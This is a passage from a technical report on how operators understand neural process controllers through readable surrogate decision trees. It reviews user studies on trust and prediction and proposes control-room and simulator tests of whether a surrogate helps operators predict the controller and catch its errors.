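|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | none | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 97% accurate | random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 97% accurate | decisive | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 76% accurate | none | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 76% accurate | random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 76% accurate | decisive | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |

Highlighting words as an explanation never raised stated trust. For the accurate classifier, highlighting either decisive or random words lowered it. For the 76% classifier, random words lowered it and decisive words made no difference. For the classifier that was nearly always wrong, trust was about 2 with or without highlighting.

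People who saw no explanation said they trusted the accurate classifier most, yet they rarely gave up a right answer for its wrong one. Those who saw the decisive words said they trusted it less but gave up right answers six times as often. Participants followed the classifier's good advice about four times as readily as its bad advice when they saw no highlighting, but followed both about equally when they saw the decisive words. A faithful explanation therefore seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

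This result is fragile. The classifier was right 97% of the time, so each person had at most about one chance to follow a wrong prediction, and each condition had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their measure of reliance ambiguous and say it needs validation. They suggest that people may respond to a reason without thinking about it, and cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which even an empty reason made people more willing to grant a request, unless granting it had serious consequences. This can't fully explain the result, because random words had a weaker effect than decisive ones, but it does raise the question of how carefully operators read explanations after seeing many in one shift.

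Random words may even have made some people more careful. With the 76% classifier, participants sometimes started with the same wrong answer as the classifier and then corrected it. They did so in 19% of cases with random words, 9% with decisive words and 5% with none.

The study also shows why it isn't enough to ask operators whether they find a controller predictable. The worst classifier always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so anyone who noticed this could have predicted both equally well. Yet participants rated the worst classifier's predictability at about 2 and the best one's at about 3, apparently because they were rating how often each was right.

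Highlighted words explain one decision at a time, whereas a surrogate gives a rule for all of them. Judging a tweet also differs from running a process, where a wrong action changes the next reading. The lesson for plant studies is mainly to measure behaviour as well as use a questionnaire, because a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

### Reading the rule is not predicting the controller

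Some experiments have asked people to predict the actions of readable controllers like those described in this report. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three controllers for the cart-pole: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. Participants worked out what each controller would do in five states. Calculating a real network's output by hand is impractical, so the researchers simplified the network by making its weights binary and removing its nonlinear functions.

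Participants still rated the tree and the rule list as clearly easier to interpret and use than the network, and finished faster with both. When they saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up. However, the main results don't include the share of predictions that were right. Ease of reading also didn't indicate quality, since the rule list earned an average return of 414, compared with 499.5 for the tree.

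The rule that people read in this experiment was the controller itself, so the results are relevant to a surrogate that replaces the original policy. The experiment didn't test what happens when people read one controller while another is running.

The Ms. Pac-Man studies come closer, because their trees imitate a network. Qian and Zhao gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a tree and some game states. In four trials, participants worked out which action the tree would choose, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 ("I would not rely on this model's decisions at all") to 5. Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 people for ReShap, but reported the answers, times and ratings only in charts.

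A question from the second study shows that the task only requires comparing numbers. It gives values of 6,892.5 for feature 12, 765.0 for feature 4 and 6,187.5 for feature 2. All three are below their thresholds in the first paper's tree (14,173.3, 2,304.7 and 6,694.6), so the answer is action 7. A participant can get this right without knowing anything about the game. A neural network computes the features from the screen image, so they have no meaning, and nobody could tell by looking at the threshold for feature 12 if it was too high.

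The same question contains values in the thousands, which fit the tree from the earlier paper. The tree printed in the ReShap paper begins by testing feature 13 against 0.81, and its other thresholds are similarly small. The 50 participants were therefore probably reading an outdated surrogate, and operators in a control room could be shown one too.

Both studies score people against the tree and not against the network. The two scores are related. If a person reads the surrogate correctly with probability $a$, and the surrogate agrees with the neural policy in a fraction $F$ of states, the person predicts the neural policy correctly in about

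$$a \times F$$

of the states, ignoring lucky mistakes and assuming that reading errors are no more common where the two disagree. In the game RoadRunner, one of Qian and Zhao's trees agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states. Someone who read that tree perfectly would still be wrong about the network nearly half the time.

$F$ also has to be measured on the version of the surrogate that people see. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut down to three levels to fit the page, but they measured fidelity on the full trees.

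Rewriting the rule in plain language can widen the gap. Qian and colleagues had a language model turn a path through the tree into a few sentences about why "the agent" chose its action. One of these explanations describes the agent as highly certain and gives a confidence of about 99.7%. That figure is the share of training rows in the leaf with the same action (75,899 of 76,141), not a measure of how sure the network was. The prompt for the explanation contained only the tree and the state. An operator could not tell this from the text.

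Both papers describe a second task in which people watch clips of the network and the surrogate playing and rate their trust in each. But the experiments they report collected ratings of the tree only. Every participant saw the tree, so there was no comparison group without it, and the claim that the method improves human understanding has little support.

### What is known from process operation

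None of the participants in these experiments was running a process. An experiment published in 2024 came closer to an operator's job by using a simulated formaldehyde plant. Decision support improved performance but could lower situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the process is doing and where it is heading. The experiment didn't test a surrogate that differs from the running controller, but it suggests that operators who perform well with decision support may not be ready to take over when that support is wrong.

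In a trial like the one at Yokkaichi, where operators chose which recommendations to type in, a log of their choices can show how often they accepted the advice. If an engineer later marks which recommendations were poor, the log can also show whether operators rejected the right ones.

### A prediction test for the control room

A plant can find out whether its own surrogate helps by asking the operators to predict the neural policy's next move. The important part is the choice of questions. Suppose the two controllers agree in 95% of the plant's readings, and that a test produced these scores:

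| States | Share of readings | Correct without surrogate | Correct with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers agree | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Controllers disagree | 5% | 60% | 15% |
| Weighted average | | 69.5% | 91% |

In the states where the surrogate and the policy disagree, the surrogate has made operators nearly always wrong, though they were usually right without it. Judged by the average alone, it looks like a great success. Twenty questions drawn at random from the log would contain about one state where the two disagree, and there is a 36% chance that they would contain none, so the engineer has to pick those states deliberately.

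For the tank, we can draw suitable questions from the earlier four-leaf tree and its neural policy. We again use the simple version of the neural policy, which has no fault during surges.

| Change in level error | Neural policy's valve | Tree's valve |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 cm | 48% to 52% | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| +2 to +10 cm | 54% to 70% | stays at 62.5% |
| +12 to +13 cm | 74% to 76% | 62.5% to 87.5% |
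| steady at +6.5 cm | 63% | 62.5% |

An operator who has learned the tree expects the valve to make a large jump when the level crosses the setpoint. The real valve moves by only 4 points, so the operator might report it as stuck.

The test could run as follows.

1. Collect about 24 situations from the logs and the simulator. In half of them, the surrogate and the neural policy should take clearly different actions. Include disturbances and some cases where an expert considers the neural policy's action wrong.
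2. Show each situation on the operators' normal screens, with the recent trends, and freeze the display just before the controller acts.
3. Ask where the valve will go next, how sure the operator is, and whether the operator would leave the controller in automatic.
4. Use half of the situations for a round without the surrogate and the other half for a round with it. Swap the halves between operators, so that one set of questions doesn't happen to be easier. Don't reveal any answers until the end.
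5. Score the predictions against what the neural policy did, separately for the states where the controllers agree and disagree. Collect trust ratings after each round.

The round without the surrogate has to come first, because operators can't forget a rule after reading it. Practice will then help a little in the second round, which favours the surrogate. If predictions still get worse where the controllers disagree, the engineer should take the result seriously. With 12 operators, each combination of state and round has 72 answers. Answers from one person tend to be alike, so comparing each operator's two scores is better than treating the 72 answers as independent.

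Error detection should be tested in the training simulator because it requires a moving process. The engineer can make the simulated controller close the valve during a surge, or hold the valve still while the level climbs, and record which operators take over and how quickly. Some runs should contain no fault, because an operator who always takes over would catch every fault but also keep switching off a working controller.

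If the surrogate makes operators' predictions worse where the controllers disagree, the screen could show both valve openings side by side, or blank the rule where it is known to be inaccurate. Either change would need another test. If the surrogate improves neither prediction nor error detection, it should come off the screen even if the operators like it, because it raises their confidence without giving them a reason to be more confident.

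A surrogate that replaces the policy needs a shorter test. Operators read the same rule that controls the valve, so the test doesn't need questions about where the explanation and the controller disagree. It only needs to check whether reading the rule helps operators find mistakes in it. The engineer can give them a correct copy of the tree and a copy with one wrong threshold, and see whether they can identify the wrong one.

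When a neural policy and its surrogate are updated, the operators who knew the old surrogate best may make the least accurate predictions about the new controller, so they should be among the first to repeat the test.
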